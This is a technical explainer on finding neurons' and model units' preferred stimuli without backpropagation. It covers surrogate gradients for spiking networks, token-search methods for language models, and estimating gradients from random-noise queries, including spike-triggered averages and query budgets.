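# Stimulus search in place of backpropagation for analysing a network that cannot be differentiated

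## What gradients tell an analyst, and why some networks do not supply them

Neural networks, artificial or biological, consist of many simple parts, and nobody wrote down what each part does. One common way to study a network is to pick a single part, called the *unit*, and find out which inputs make it respond. The unit may be an artificial neuron in an image classifier, a cell or recording site in a monkey's visual cortex, or one output of a language model that a company runs on its own servers. Analysts of artificial networks usually study a unit with derivatives, which they compute from the network's equations. Neuroscientists have no such equations for the brain, so they use *stimulus search*, in which they show stimuli, record the responses and let an optimiser propose the next stimuli. The method applies to any *black box*, meaning any system that an analyst can query but not differentiate.

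### The input gradient

Mathematically, a unit is a function f that takes an input x, a list of n numbers, and returns one number f(x), the response. For an image, the n numbers are the pixel values in each colour channel. For a biological neuron, the response might be the number of spikes in a fixed window after the image appears. A *query* is one presentation of an input together with the resulting response. A biological neuron's response to the same input varies, unlike an artificial neuron's, so its f(x) is the average response over many presentations, and a single query returns that average plus noise.

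The *input gradient*, written ∇f(x), is the list of the n partial derivatives ∂f/∂xᵢ. Each entry is the rate at which the response changes when one input number changes and the rest stay fixed. Together they predict the effect of any small change d to the input, including combinations that nobody has tried:

f(x + d) ≈ f(x) + ∇f(x) · d

Among all small steps of a given length, the step along the gradient raises the response fastest. An analyst who wants a strong response can therefore take that step again and again,

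x ← x + η∇f(x)

where η sets the step size. Finding an input that makes a unit respond as strongly as possible is *activation maximisation*, and the input it returns is the unit's *preferred stimulus*, or in much of neuroscience its most exciting image. Machine-learning researchers speak of *feature visualisation* when they use the result to interpret the unit.

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied the procedure to a classifier they had trained on 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. They held the network's weights fixed, started from a blank image and adjusted its pixels to maximise one class's score minus a penalty on large pixel values. They used the raw class score in f, rather than the probability that the network computes from it, because an optimiser can raise the probability of "goose" by lowering the scores of the other classes.

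### Why backpropagation is cheap

*Backpropagation* is the algorithm that computes all n derivatives in one backward pass through a network whose equations are known. The survey *Automatic Differentiation in Machine Learning* (Baydin, Pearlmutter and colleagues, 2015) illustrates it with the function f(x₁, x₂) = ln x₁ + x₁x₂ − sin x₂ at the point (2, 5). The forward pass computes ln 2 = 0.693, then 2 × 5 = 10, then sin 5 = −0.959, and combines them into 11.652. The program records these intermediate values.

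The backward pass for f = ln x₁ + x₁x₂ − sin x₂ at (2, 5) starts at the output and works towards the inputs. The derivative of f is 1 with respect to the logarithm and the product, and −1 with respect to the sine. The logarithm has slope 1/2 at x₁ = 2 and the product has slope 5 in x₁, so ∂f/∂x₁ = 5.5. For x₂, the product contributes 2 and the sine contributes −cos 5 = −0.284, so ∂f/∂x₂ = 1.716. The same pass gives both derivatives, and it visits each operation once however many inputs the function has.

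Computing the whole gradient therefore takes a small multiple of the computation needed to evaluate f once, and the multiple does not grow with n. Baydin and colleagues give an upper bound of 6 and a typical value of 2 to 3, counted in operations; *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) gives a usual value of 4 to 5. Numerical analysts call this the cheap gradient principle, which *Differentiable Programming for Differential Equations* (2024) traces to an observation by Phil Wolfe. In *On the complexity of nonsmooth automatic differentiation*, Bolte, Boustany and colleagues (2022) proved that the principle also holds for nonsmooth networks with standard activation and loss functions. The drawback is higher memory use, since the program must keep the results of the forward pass until the backward pass has used them.

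Without the equations, the obvious substitute is to nudge one input number at a time and see what happens:

∂f/∂xᵢ ≈ (f(x + heᵢ) − f(x)) / h

Here h is a small step and eᵢ picks out the i-th number. The whole gradient takes n + 1 queries, one for the starting input and one for each nudge. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, a standard size for image classifiers, has 150,528 numbers, so one gradient takes 150,529 queries. At 250 ms an image, a realistic pace for a monkey watching a screen, a single step of the ascent takes about 10.5 hours.

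*XDream* (Xiao and Kreiman, 2020), a paper on software that searches for images that excite visual neurons, treats 10,000 presentations as an accessible number for a typical experiment, which would take about 42 minutes at the same pace. The finite-difference gradient would require as many presentations as fifteen such experiments.

Noise also adds error. If single responses vary with standard deviation σ, the error on each estimated derivative is about √2·σ/h. The approximation needs a small h, which makes this error larger. A barely visible change to one pixel will almost certainly change a cortical neuron's response by far less than the response ordinarily varies from one presentation to the next, so even the 10.5 hours would yield mostly noise.

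### Three reasons for a missing gradient

Researchers call a system "not differentiable" for three quite different reasons, and the remedy depends on which one applies.

**The equations are unknown.** The brain is a clear example. *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), an essay by a researcher of artificial networks, notes that even a complete connectome, the graph of which neurons connect to which, would omit how strong the connections are and whether they excite or inhibit. Backpropagation multiplies local slopes along every path from output to input. Those slopes depend on the connection strengths and on values from the forward pass, which *Gradients without Backpropagation* (2022) describes as its "tape". An experimenter with an electrode has neither the connection strengths nor those values.

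An outsider studying a language model through a commercial interface is in much the same position. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) sorts access to AI systems by what it lets an auditor do. Black-box access allows only queries. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as activations or the probabilities of possible outputs. White-box access gives the auditor full access to the system. Methods that use gradients need white-box access, or an arrangement in which the auditor can run any computation on the model but cannot copy its parameters. The resemblance to the brain is only partial, because the company chooses to withhold the gradient and its own engineers can backpropagate through the model whenever they like. An auditor may therefore do better to negotiate for that access than to design a stimulus search.

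Each query also matters more when studying a brain than when studying an artificial network. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) notes that many neuroscience methods put considerable effort into getting the most out of few noisy samples, a problem that interpreters of artificial networks do not have.

**The equations are known, but the derivative is zero or undefined.** A model of a spiking neuron emits a spike when its voltage crosses a threshold. Plotted against voltage, the output is a step, with zero slope on either side of the threshold and an undefined slope at it. Backpropagation through such a model returns zeros, which are correct but useless. Hard routing, in which a network sends each input to whichever sub-network scores highest, has the same problem because a tiny change in the scores does not change the choice. Engineers can often get around a step by substituting a smooth slope,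 called a *surrogate gradient*, during the backward pass. Kinks are a much milder problem. The common activation function max(x, 0) has no derivative at exactly zero, but Simonyan and colleagues let the gradient through where x is positive and block it elsewhere.

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or word fragments from a fixed vocabulary, and first turns each token into a vector. The response is a smooth function of these vectors, so it has a gradient, but a step along that gradient produces a vector that matches no token. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024) warn in *Fluent dreaming for language models* that rounding an optimised vector to the nearest token can lose most of the activation.

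The usual workaround keeps to real tokens and uses the gradient only to rank possible swaps. Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026), in *ADAPT*, tested how good that ranking is on 50 units inside Gemma 2 2B, a small open language model. For each unit, they tried replacement tokens from the 1,024 that the gradient ranked highest and recorded which ones raised the response. The successful swaps were spread almost evenly across the ranks, although the largest gains clustered near the top. A derivative describes infinitesimal changes, whereas replacing one word with another is a large change. They also compared methods on 486 units. A search that used no gradients, and only appended plausible tokens and kept the best results, beat the standard gradient-guided method on 43.6% of them. Losing the gradient is therefore less of a handicap for an analyst working with text than for one working with images.

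**The derivative exists, but the software does not compute it.** This is often true of scientific simulators written in old code, and of networks compiled to run fast on a phone without a backward pass. The problem can be fixed by programming. Baydin and colleagues stress that automatic differentiation, the general technique of which backpropagation is a special case, works on ordinary code with branches, loops and recursion, because it needs only the sequence of arithmetic operations that the program carried out. However, it follows the branch that the program took and ignores that a slightly different input might have taken another, so a simulator with a hard decision inside it can return a derivative that looks valid but misses the decision entirely.

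A system can lack a gradient for more than one of these reasons. An old simulator of spiking neurons, for example, needs both a rewrite and a way to handle its thresholds. Separating the reasons is still worth doing before collecting data, because if a few changes to the code would provide a derivative, making them is better than spending hours on queries.

### What analysts use gradients for

Climbing towards a preferred stimulus is the best-known use of the gradient, but analysts put derivatives to at least four others.

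| Use | Derivative of the response with respect to | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred stimulus | the input, at each step of a long climb | an input that drives the unit strongly |
| Sensitivities and invariances | the input, around one chosen point | changes that alter the response, and changes that leave it alone |
| Attribution to input parts | the input, at one chosen point | a map of the pixels or words that matter |
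| Attribution to internal parts | the activity of other units in the network | the internal units that the response depends on |
| Changes to weights | the connection strengths | a network that behaves differently |

Whether stimulus search can replace the gradient must be judged separately for each row of the table. Finding a strong image is enough for the first row, even if the search never estimates a derivative, but that image does not show which pixels mattered in another photograph. Kar, Kornblith and Fedorenko (2022), in *Interpretability of artificial neural network models in artificial Intelligence vs. neuroscience*, observe that both AI and neuroscience can use optimal stimuli and attribution, so a neuroscientist has reason to want more than the first row.

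One reason to look for a neuron's preferred stimuli is to find out what causes it to respond. A neuron that responds to photographs of dogs might detect the whole head, or only an ear, or fur. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, argue that optimisation separates the cause of the response from features that merely accompany that cause in photographs. They also found that unconstrained gradient ascent produces images full of high-frequency noise, to which the network responds strongly, so even an analyst with perfect gradients has to restrict the images.

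An analyst can find a unit's sensitivities and invariances from the gradient at a single point. One direction raises the response fastest, and the n − 1 directions perpendicular to it leave the response unchanged to first order. At a preferred stimulus the gradient is zero, so the analyst needs second derivatives to tell which changes the unit tolerates. For the 224 × 224 image, the full table of second derivatives has about 22.7 billion entries. An analyst who has the network's equations doesn't need to compute the whole table, because two nested passes of automatic differentiation give the curvature information for any chosen direction, with computation that grows only in proportion to n.

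A single backward pass is enough to attribute a network's output to parts of its input. Simonyan and colleagues took the size of the derivative at each pixel, kept the largest value across the colour channels and called the result a saliency map. To test the maps, they used them to draw boxes around objects in a public competition, with a network trained only on class labels, not object positions. Their error was 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winning entry, which did not have that restriction. The maps clearly carry information about where the object is, but this does not test whether they explain the network's decision.

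Backpropagation can attribute a unit's response to internal parts of the network with almost no extra computation. On its way to the input, the backward pass computes the derivative of the response with respect to every intermediate value, as the survey by Baydin and colleagues explains, so one pass covers every neuron between the input and the unit. A query returns only the unit's response. Neuroscientists who want to know about the parts that produced it also have to record from them or intervene on them, for instance with optogenetics, which lets an experimenter silence or activate chosen neurons.

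The backward pass also computes the derivatives with respect to the connection strengths, which training uses to adjust those strengths. An analyst can use them to edit a network or to fine-tune it, which Casper and colleagues recommend as a way to uncover harmful abilities that ordinary prompts do not reveal. Stimulus search changes the input but not the connection strengths.

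## Checking whether a gradient can be restored

An analyst who has a network's weights should try to repair the backward pass before planning a stimulus search. This is possible for spiking models, networks with rounded numbers, old simulators and open language models, and it often takes only a small change. According to the review *Surrogate Gradient Learning in Spiking Neural Networks* (2019), most machine-learning toolkits make it straightforward to replace a threshold's slope with a smooth one.

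### Giving a spiking neuron a slope

Eshraghian, Ward and colleagues (2021), in *Training Spiking Neural Networks Using Lessons from Deep Learning*, write the most common model of a spiking neuron in two lines:

U[t] = βU[t−1] + WX[t] − θS[t−1]

S[t] = 1 if U[t] > θ, and 0 otherwise

U is the neuron's membrane voltage at time step t, X is its input, and W is the strength of the connection. β, which is below 1, is the fraction of the voltage kept from one step to the next. After a spike (S = 1), the last term of the first equation lowers the voltage by the threshold θ.

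Suppose β = 0.9, W = 0.5 and θ = 1, the previous voltage was 0.6 without a spike, and the input is 0.8. The new voltage is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.94, so the neuron does not spike. By the chain rule, the derivative of the spike with respect to the input is the slope of the threshold function times W. That slope is zero at 0.94, so the derivative is zero, even though an input just above 0.92 would have produced a spike.

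With a surrogate gradient from the sigmoid 1/(1 + e^(θ−U)), whose slope is 0.25 at this voltage, the derivative becomes 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125. The forward pass still uses the hard threshold, so the neuron's response does not change. Researchers developed the method to train spiking networks, which requires derivatives with respect to the weights, but the same substitution gives derivatives with respect to the input. It is especially useful when the neuron is silent, because a search that uses only spike counts gets zero from every nearby input, while the surrogate gradient still indicates which changes would bring the voltage closer to the threshold.

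The smooth slope has a theoretical basis if the neuron is noisy. Gygax and Zenke (2024), in *Elucidating the theoretical underpinnings of surrogate gradient learning in spiking neural networks*, consider a neuron that fires with a probability that rises smoothly with its voltage. For a single such neuron, the surrogate gradient equals the true derivative of the firing probability, provided that the analyst picks the smooth function that describes the noise. In networks with several layers, the two are no longer exactly equal, but theory still supports matching the function to the noise. Without noise, there is no smooth curve to match, because the neuron's true curve is the step itself, and steepening the surrogate to approach the step brings back the original problem.

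An analyst can instead change the model so that it has an exact gradient. In *Gradient Descent for Spiking Neural Networks*, Huh and Sejnowski (2017) replaced the threshold with a narrow range of voltages over which a neuron's output grows gradually. They trained networks of 30 and 80 neurons this way, and for one task they shrank the range to zero after training and ran the network with ordinary thresholds. The gradient is exact only for the modified model, so an analyst who modifies an existing network has to check that its responses have not changed much.

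### Rounding, routing and old code

Engineers often round a network's numbers to a few levels so that it runs on cheaper hardware. Rounding is a step function, so its slope is zero on every step. The usual fix is the *straight-through estimator*, which Eshraghian and colleagues credit to Geoffrey Hinton. It rounds in the forward pass but treats rounding as having a slope of 1 in the backward pass. Rounded weights obstruct training but not the input gradient, because the weights stay fixed while the input changes. An analyst needs the estimator only where the network also rounds its activations.

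The same estimator also works with random inputs. In *Visual Explanations from Spiking Neural Networks using Interspike Intervals*, Kim and Panda (2021) studied an image classifier that turns each pixel into a random train of spikes, with more spikes for higher intensities. A single spike has no useful derivative with respect to the pixel, but the average number of spikes rises in proportion to intensity, so using a constant slope as the derivative is correct on average.

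For a hard router, the analyst can keep the router's choice in the forward pass and differentiate a weighted mixture of the sub-networks in the backward pass. This requires also running the sub-networks that the router did not choose, because the mixture's gradient depends on their outputs.

An analyst who rewrites old software to make it differentiable should check that the new version returns the same responses as the old one on varied inputs before looking at its gradients, because the gradient of a faulty rewrite describes a different network. Some spiking networks were converted from trained conventional networks. For these, the analyst can use the exact gradients of the original network, although Eshraghian and colleagues point out that the conversion is always an approximation.

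### Proposing words with the gradient

Language models need a different repair, since the network is differentiable and only its input is discrete. Thompson and colleagues find preferred stimuli with Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO), which extends Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), an earlier technique for attacking language models. Both methods represent each position in the prompt as a list with one entry per token in the vocabulary: 1 for the token present and 0 for every other. Multiplying this list by the table of token vectors gives the usual input to the network, so the backward pass can continue through the multiplication. It returns a number for every possible token at every position, estimating how much the response would change if that token were there.

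EPO uses these gradient values only to shortlist replacement tokens. It keeps eight prompts of 12 tokens each. In every round, it takes the 512 most promising tokens at each position, makes 32 variants of each prompt by swapping one token for a shortlisted one, and runs the model on all of them to find the best. For each of the eight places in the population, it selects for a different balance between a strong response and fluent text, meaning text that a language model can predict well. Over 300 rounds, this comes to about 2,400 backward passes and 76,800 candidate prompts, so most of the work is querying the model. The whole search takes about 200 seconds on one graphics processor.

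Thompson and colleagues tried EPO on the open model Pythia-12B. One neuron responded to phrases such as "for example" and "i.e.", and they used EPO to find that it responded even more strongly to combinations like "ie for example" and to the misspelling "exmaple". A search through ordinary text would be unlikely to turn up many of these prompts. However, across 60 runs on this neuron from different random starting prompts, the strongest response ranged from 2.4 to 10.2, so a single run is an unreliable guide to the neuron's maximum.

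Later work has tested the method on *latents*, directions in a model's internal activity that are identified by a separate network, a sparse autoencoder, and that each seem to represent one concept. *ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025) compared methods on 205 latents, counting only reasonably fluent text. EPO produced a stronger response than the best example from a training corpus for 95.1% of latents. For 97.3%, it also beat a prompt written by GPT-4o, which was given corpus examples and a description of the latent. A variant that periodically has a second language model rewrite the weakest parts of the prompt did better than plain EPO on 60% of latents and worse on 37%. These results show that optimisation beats informed guessing, but the GPT-4o baseline is not a stimulus search because it did not use measured responses to improve later attempts.

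Cardoso and colleagues ran that comparison and found that the gradient's advantage largely disappears. On their 486 latents, EPO beat the gradient-free search that appends plausible tokens on 49.8% and lost on 50.2%. They scored only the response, which puts EPO at a disadvantage because it also optimises for fluency. GCG, which ignores fluency, did somewhat better than the gradient-free search overall. It did better in the model's early layers, but slightly worse in the last ones.

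The paper's own method, ADAPT, starts with a gradient-free search and then refines the results, choosing at random between swaps proposed using the gradient and swaps to which the language model itself assigns high probability. It beat GCG on 70.4% of latents and the gradient-free search on 84.0%. An analyst who works on text and has access to the weights should therefore use the gradient as one of several sources of proposals and start from more than one prompt.

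### How a restored gradient goes wrong

A surrogate gradient is biased, meaning that it differs systematically from the true gradient, and the difference depends on which smooth function is used. Eshraghian and colleagues recommend the slope of an arctangent, the default in their software, but add that they do not know why it works so well. For a voltage just below the threshold, as in the example above, the arctangent gives a slope of 0.31 and the sigmoid 0.25. For a voltage a full unit below, the arctangent gives 0.03 and the sigmoid 0.20, so switching between them changes how much such quiet neurons count by a factor of almost seven. Gygax and Zenke note that training tolerates the choice of function well. However, training can correct its course over thousands of updates, while a map read off a single backward pass has no later updates to correct it.

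The bias can also reverse the gradient's sign. Gygax and Zenke built a small network in which one neuron feeds two others, one exciting the output and the other inhibiting it. Every neuron uses a steep sigmoid, so the true gradient exists, and they compared it with a surrogate gradient based on a sigmoid a quarter as steep. The inhibitory route has the stronger connection (0.1 against 0.05), but its neuron is near its maximum output and barely responds to more input.

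| | Slope, excitatory neuron | Slope, inhibitory neuron | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| True gradient | 0.070 | 0.007 | 0.05 × 0.070 − 0.1 × 0.007 = +0.003 |
| Surrogate gradient | 0.227 | 0.173 | 0.05 × 0.227 − 0.1 × 0.173 = −0.006 |

The remaining factors in the derivative are positive, so the derivative has the same sign as the net effect. More input to the first neuron raises the output, but the surrogate gradient has the opposite sign, so an analyst who followed it to raise the output would lower it. The sign is wrong because the flatter sigmoid treats a saturated neuron as if it could still respond.

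A surrogate gradient need not be the exact gradient of any function, although the 2019 review suggested thinking of it as the gradient of a smoother one. Gygax and Zenke tested this idea by adding up the surrogate gradient around a closed loop in the space of the network's weights. For the gradient of any function, the total must be zero because the function has the same value at the start and end of the loop. The total was zero for the true gradient but not for the surrogate. The same can presumably happen with inputs, in which case an ascent could keep changing the input without getting any higher.

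Kim and Panda used surrogate gradients to make heatmaps of the image regions that mattered to an 11-layer spiking classifier, and found that the maps were blurred and hardly distinguished one region from another. They attribute this to approximation errors that accumulate as the backward pass goes through more layers. Their evidence is that the maps vary less from pixel to pixel than maps made from the spikes alone. This comparison measures contrast, not whether either map is right.

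### Testing it

None of these failures causes an error message, so the analyst has to check for them by comparing predicted changes in the response with measured ones. For a small change d to the input x, the change predicted from the restored gradient is ∇f(x) · d. Two forward passes through the original network, with its thresholds and rounding intact, give the actual change, f(x + d) − f(x). The analyst repeats this for many changes at several inputs and checks whether the signs agree and whether larger predicted changes correspond to larger measured ones.

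The restored gradient itself is a better choice for d than random pixel noise, and parts of it, such as the gradient within one patch of the image, can be tested next. In an image with 150,528 numbers, a random direction typically captures only about 1/388 of the gradient's length, so both the predicted and the measured changes will be tiny.

The size of the change matters too. For the spiking neuron above, the surrogate predicts that raising the input by 0.1 adds 0.0125 spikes. The measured change is 0, and for a rise of 0.13 it is 1. Neither result shows that the surrogate is wrong, because it can only describe the average behaviour over a range of inputs. A fair test therefore compares its prediction with the measured change averaged over slightly perturbed versions of x, using changes about as large as the steps of the planned ascent. If the model is random, using the same random seed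 for both passes removes much of the noise.

How close the agreement must be depends on what the gradient is used for. Climbing towards a preferred stimulus only requires the response to rise along each proposed step, which the analyst can confirm with a forward pass. A sensitivity map requires the sizes to be right in many directions at once. If the test fails, a different smooth function or width may pass it, and trying several takes little effort.

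Cardoso and colleagues ran a version of this test for text. They tried highly ranked token swaps and found that the ranking poorly predicted which ones would help. When they drew tokens from the whole vocabulary instead, the better-ranked ones included more improvements. The gradient can thus separate promising tokens from unpromising ones but cannot identify the best one, which is why these methods need so many forward passes.

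### When an altered backward pass beats the exact one

An analyst should not always aim to match the exact gradient. In *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks*, Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń (2025) altered the backward pass of image classifiers whose exact gradient was already available. The exact gradient passes back through max(z, 0) only if z is positive. They replaced this rule with a gate that opens gradually as z increases. If z varies around its current value with standard deviation σ, the gate is open with probability Φ(z/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.6 and z = −0.3, the soft gate passes 31% of the signal and the exact one passes nothing. They also softened max pooling, which forwards only the largest of several neighbouring values.

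Steps in gradient ascent are large enough to open or close many gates, and a soft gate partly accounts for these changes in advance. In ten steps from an ordinary photograph, ascent with the altered backward pass added recognisable features of the target class, such as the neck, eyes and beak of an ostrich, while ascent with the exact gradient mostly added noise.

Satkiewicz and colleagues also scored both kinds of backward pass on 1,000 photographs, using three networks, four procedures and five measures. The altered pass did better in 46 of the 60 comparisons and worse in 7, and the other 7 were inconclusive. One of the measures, infidelity, is close to the test described above. It compares the change in class score that a map predicts for a perturbed image with the actual change. For maps made by a short ascent, the altered pass reduced infidelity by a factor of 2.8 to 5.5, depending on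 the network.

The case for better pictures is weaker than the case for better maps, because it rests on looking at examples. Satkiewicz and colleagues also made the comparison with plain gradient ascent, without the restrictions that analysts normally put on the image. The altered ascent often gave more similar maps for different classes than the exact one did. They attribute this to features that classes share, but it could also mean that the altered rule favours natural-looking structure whatever the target. They tested only class scores and leave hidden units to future work. An analyst can find out which ascent works better for a particular unit by running both and measuring the unit's response to each final image with an ordinary forward pass.

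## Estimating the gradient from responses alone

Without a backward pass to repair, an analyst must estimate the gradient from queries. The analyst does better to change every pixel at once by random amounts, then see which changes accompanied a higher response, because nudging one pixel at a time is too slow and too noisy.

### Random directions

Write d for the number of input numbers (n in the earlier sections) and N for the number of queries. Let ε be a list of d independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The analyst shows the stimulus x + σε, where σ sets the size of the perturbation, and computes

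ĝ = [(f(x + σε) − f(x)) / σ] ε ≈ (∇f(x) · ε) ε

The bracket is the slope of the response in the direction ε. A single estimate is poor because it points either along ε or directly away from it, but the errors cancel when estimates from many directions are averaged. Suppose the gradient is (3, 1). The direction (1, 1) has slope 4 and gives the estimate (4, 4), and the direction (1, −1) has slope 2 and gives (2, −2). Their average is (3, 1). In general, the product of two different entries of ε averages zero and the square of each entry averages one, so the average of ĝ over many directions is the gradient.

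Subtracting f(x) removes a baseline that would otherwise add a lot of noise, and it leaves this average unchanged because ε averages zero. In *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017) instead removed the baseline by testing perturbations in opposite pairs, ε and −ε. They used the estimator to train networks that play video games. Their method is an *evolution strategy*, an optimiser that samples candidates around a current point and moves towards the better ones. CMA-ES, the best-known version, also adapts the spread of the candidates.

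### The gradient of a blurred response

If σ is not small, the estimator no longer gives the gradient of f. It gives the gradient of the *smoothed response* f_σ(x), which is the average of f over all the perturbed versions of x. To see why, write this average as an integral over stimuli s, each weighted by a bell-shaped density centred on x. Moving x shifts the density but leaves f(s) alone, so only the density needs differentiating. Its derivative with respect to x is the density times (s − x)/σ², which gives

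∇f_σ(x) = E[f(s)(s − x)] / σ²

where E is the average over the stimuli. For stimuli with mean zero, such as noise around a uniform grey screen, this becomes E[s f(s)]/σ². The result is a form of Stein's lemma, which is usually written for smooth functions as E[s f(s)] = σ²E[∇f(s)]. For a smooth unit, the smoothed gradient is therefore also the average of the ordinary gradients at the stimuli shown.

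The two versions come apart for a threshold unit, with f(x) = 1 if w · x exceeds θ and 0 otherwise. Backpropagation returns zero almost everywhere, and an average of zeros is zero. The smoothed response, however, is the probability that a perturbed stimulus crosses the threshold, and that probability rises gradually:

f_σ(x) = Φ(z), with z = (w · x − θ) / (σ|w|)

∇f_σ(x) = φ(z) w / (σ|w|)

Here φ is the slope of Φ, the cumulative normal distribution. The gradient points along w, the direction an analyst wants to find.

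The perturbation has to be large enough to cross the threshold. If |w| = 1, θ = 1 and the noise around x = 0 has σ = 1, the unit fires for 15.9% of the stimuli, about 476 out of 3,000, and the smoothed gradient is 0.242w. With σ = 0.25, it fires for 0.003% of them, so 3,000 queries will most likely return only zeros.

For this single unit, the formula is the same as a surrogate gradient with Φ as the smooth function. Unlike a surrogate gradient, the smoothed gradient stays exact in a network with several layers, because it is the gradient of f_σ whatever lies between the input and the unit.

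### The spike-triggered average

Neuroscientists have long used the same estimator to map receptive fields, the patterns of light or sound that a neuron responds to. They show random noise and average the stimuli that preceded a spike. If f(s) is the expected number of spikes, this *spike-triggered average* approaches

E[s f(s)] / E[f(s)] = σ²∇f_σ(0) / E[f(s)]

The spike-triggered average is the smoothed gradient at the mean stimulus, multiplied by σ² and divided by the mean spike count. For the threshold unit above with σ = 1, it is about 1.5w, which is beyond the threshold because all the stimuli being averaged crossed it.

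In the recordings behind *Modeling spatial contrast sensitivity in responses of primate retinal ganglion cells*, experimenters showed each retina a checkerboard of 150 × 200 squares, each set randomly to black or white 85 times a second. Half an hour of this stimulus contains about 153,000 frames. Because the frames do not depend on the responses, the same recording yields a receptive field for every cell. The squares take only two values, so Stein's lemma does not strictly apply. With black coded as −1 and white as +1, each component of the average of s f(s) is half the average change in response when that square switches from black to white, with the other squares set at random.

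The method also works on artificial networks. *White Noise Analysis of Neural Networks* (2019) applies it to a handwritten-digit classifier and notes that correcting for correlations between pixels makes it equivalent to fitting the responses with linear least squares. A similar equivalence links two ways of making attribution maps. SmoothGrad averages a network's backpropagated gradients over noisy copies of an input, while C-LIME fits a linear model to the network's responses to such copies. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) uses Stein's lemma to prove that the two agree on average. With enough queries, an analyst can therefore get a SmoothGrad map of a smooth network from its responses alone.

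Some units have no gradient at the mean stimulus. Take a unit with response (w · s)², which responds equally to a pattern and to its photographic negative. Its spike-triggered average is zero. The second-order version, *spike-triggered covariance*, compares the spread of the stimuli that triggered spikes with the spread of all stimuli:

C = E[f(s) ssᵀ] / E[f(s)] − σ²I = σ⁴∇²f_σ(0) / E[f(s)]

Here ssᵀ is the table of products of every pair of stimulus values, I is the identity matrix and ∇²f_σ is the table of second derivatives of the smoothed response. For the squaring unit with |w| = 1, the stimuli that triggered spikes have variance 3σ² along w and σ² in every other direction, so w is the only direction in which C is not zero.

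Noise gives every direction of C a nonzero value. *A Low-Rank Method for Characterizing High-Level Neural Computations* describes the standard check, which is to shuffle the responses among the stimuli, recompute C and keep only the directions whose values exceed the largest one in the shuffled version. C also has far more entries than the gradient, about 8.4 million distinct ones for d = 4,096.

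Samengo and Gollisch (2012), in *Spike-triggered covariance*, point out that the original method is guaranteed to find the right directions only for Gaussian stimuli, and extend it to some non-Gaussian stimuli. Another problem is that, in a continuous stream of noise, one spike changes the probability of the next, so the average reflects both the stimulus features that drive the neuron and the effects of its own recent activity. *What causes a neuron to spike?* considers using only spikes that follow a long silence, but this also affects which stimuli enter the analysis, and the analyst has to correct for that.

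### How many queries an estimate needs

A linear unit without response noise is the easiest case, and even there the number of inputs matters a great deal. Let the gradient g have length 1, and average N estimates of the form (g · ε)ε. The component along g is close to 1. The expected squared length of the average is (N + d + 1)/N, because the N estimates also contain random components in all the other directions, and averaging shrinks these only gradually. The cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient is therefore about

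cos ≈ √(N / (N + d + 1))

A cosine of 1 means the estimated gradient points in exactly the same direction as the true gradient, and 0 means the two are perpendicular. With 3,000 queries, the cosine is 0.65 for a 64 × 64 grey image (d = 4,096) and 0.14 for a 224 × 224 colour image (d = 150,528).

Response noise makes the estimate worse. Let τ be the standard deviation of the noise in a single response, and let ρ = τ/(σ|g|) be its size relative to the variation that the stimuli cause. The d in the formula becomes (1 + ρ²)d, so noise as large as the variation from the stimuli doubles the number of queries needed for a given cosine.

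| Response noise | Cosine after 3,000 queries, d = 4,096 | Cosine after 3,000 queries, d = 150,528 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.65 | 0.14 |
| Equal to the variation the stimuli cause (ρ = 1) | 0.52 | 0.10 |
| Twice that variation (ρ = 2) | 0.36 | 0.06 |

The threshold unit has no response noise, but its all-or-nothing output loses about as much information. With σ = θ = 1 and the mean response subtracted, its cosines are 0.49 and 0.09.

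These numbers are much better than single-pixel nudges would give, though they look poor on their own. Suppose ρ = 1 and the analyst can make 150,528 queries on the colour image. Changing one pixel value at a time by σ gives a cosine of about 0.003, no better than a random direction. Changing all of them at once by random amounts of the same typical size gives 0.58. The contrast per pixel is the same, but the response changes about 388 times as much, so it stands out against the noise.

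Least squares can give a better estimate from the same data, but only under good conditions. Without response noise, it raises the cosine for d = 4,096 from 0.65 to about 0.86, and it recovers the gradient exactly once there are as many queries as inputs. For the colour image, it makes almost no difference. At ρ = 1 and d = 4,096, its cosine is about 0.39, compared with about 0.52 for the plain average, because fitting nearly as many unknowns as there are data points amplifies the noise.

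How high the cosine must be depends on how the estimate will be used. A small step along an estimate with cosine 0.14 raises the response 14% as much as an equally long step along the true gradient, and 54 times as much as a random step. The same estimate is nearly useless as a sensitivity map, since 98% of its squared length is error. Reaching a cosine of 0.9 takes about 17,500 noiseless queries for the small grey image and 642,000 for the colour image. At four images a second, that is 73 minutes and 45 hours. The retina recordings reached a reasonable number of queries only because they ran at 85 frames a second. With 153,000 frames and 30,000 squares, the formula gives a cosine of at most 0.91.

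When queries are easy to run, researchers use many more stimuli than the noiseless formula requires. *Emergence of sparse coding, balance and decorrelation* used 100,000 noise images of only 16 × 16 pixels to map the receptive fields of a simulated visual cortex. Showing that many images to a monkey at four per second would take almost seven hours.

A larger σ reduces ρ and so helps against response noise, but it also averages over a wider region, where the unit's response may curve. Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, work out the best compromise for a response with a constant curvature matrix Q:

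σ* = (2τ² / tr(Q²))^(1/4)

Here tr(Q²) is the sum of the squared curvatures over all directions. Quadrupling the noise only doubles the best perturbation size. Analysts rarely know Q in advance, so in practice they try a few sizes and keep the one that produces the fastest improvement.

### Bounds on any method

Optimisation takes many steps, each of which needs a gradient estimate, so the total number of queries also depends on the number of steps. According to the survey *How to Look Inside the Black Box* (2026), Nesterov and Spokoiny showed in 2011 that the random-direction estimator is unbiased for the smoothed gradient, but its expected squared length is about d times that of the true gradient. The optimiser therefore has to take correspondingly smaller steps, and the number of steps grows in proportion to d.

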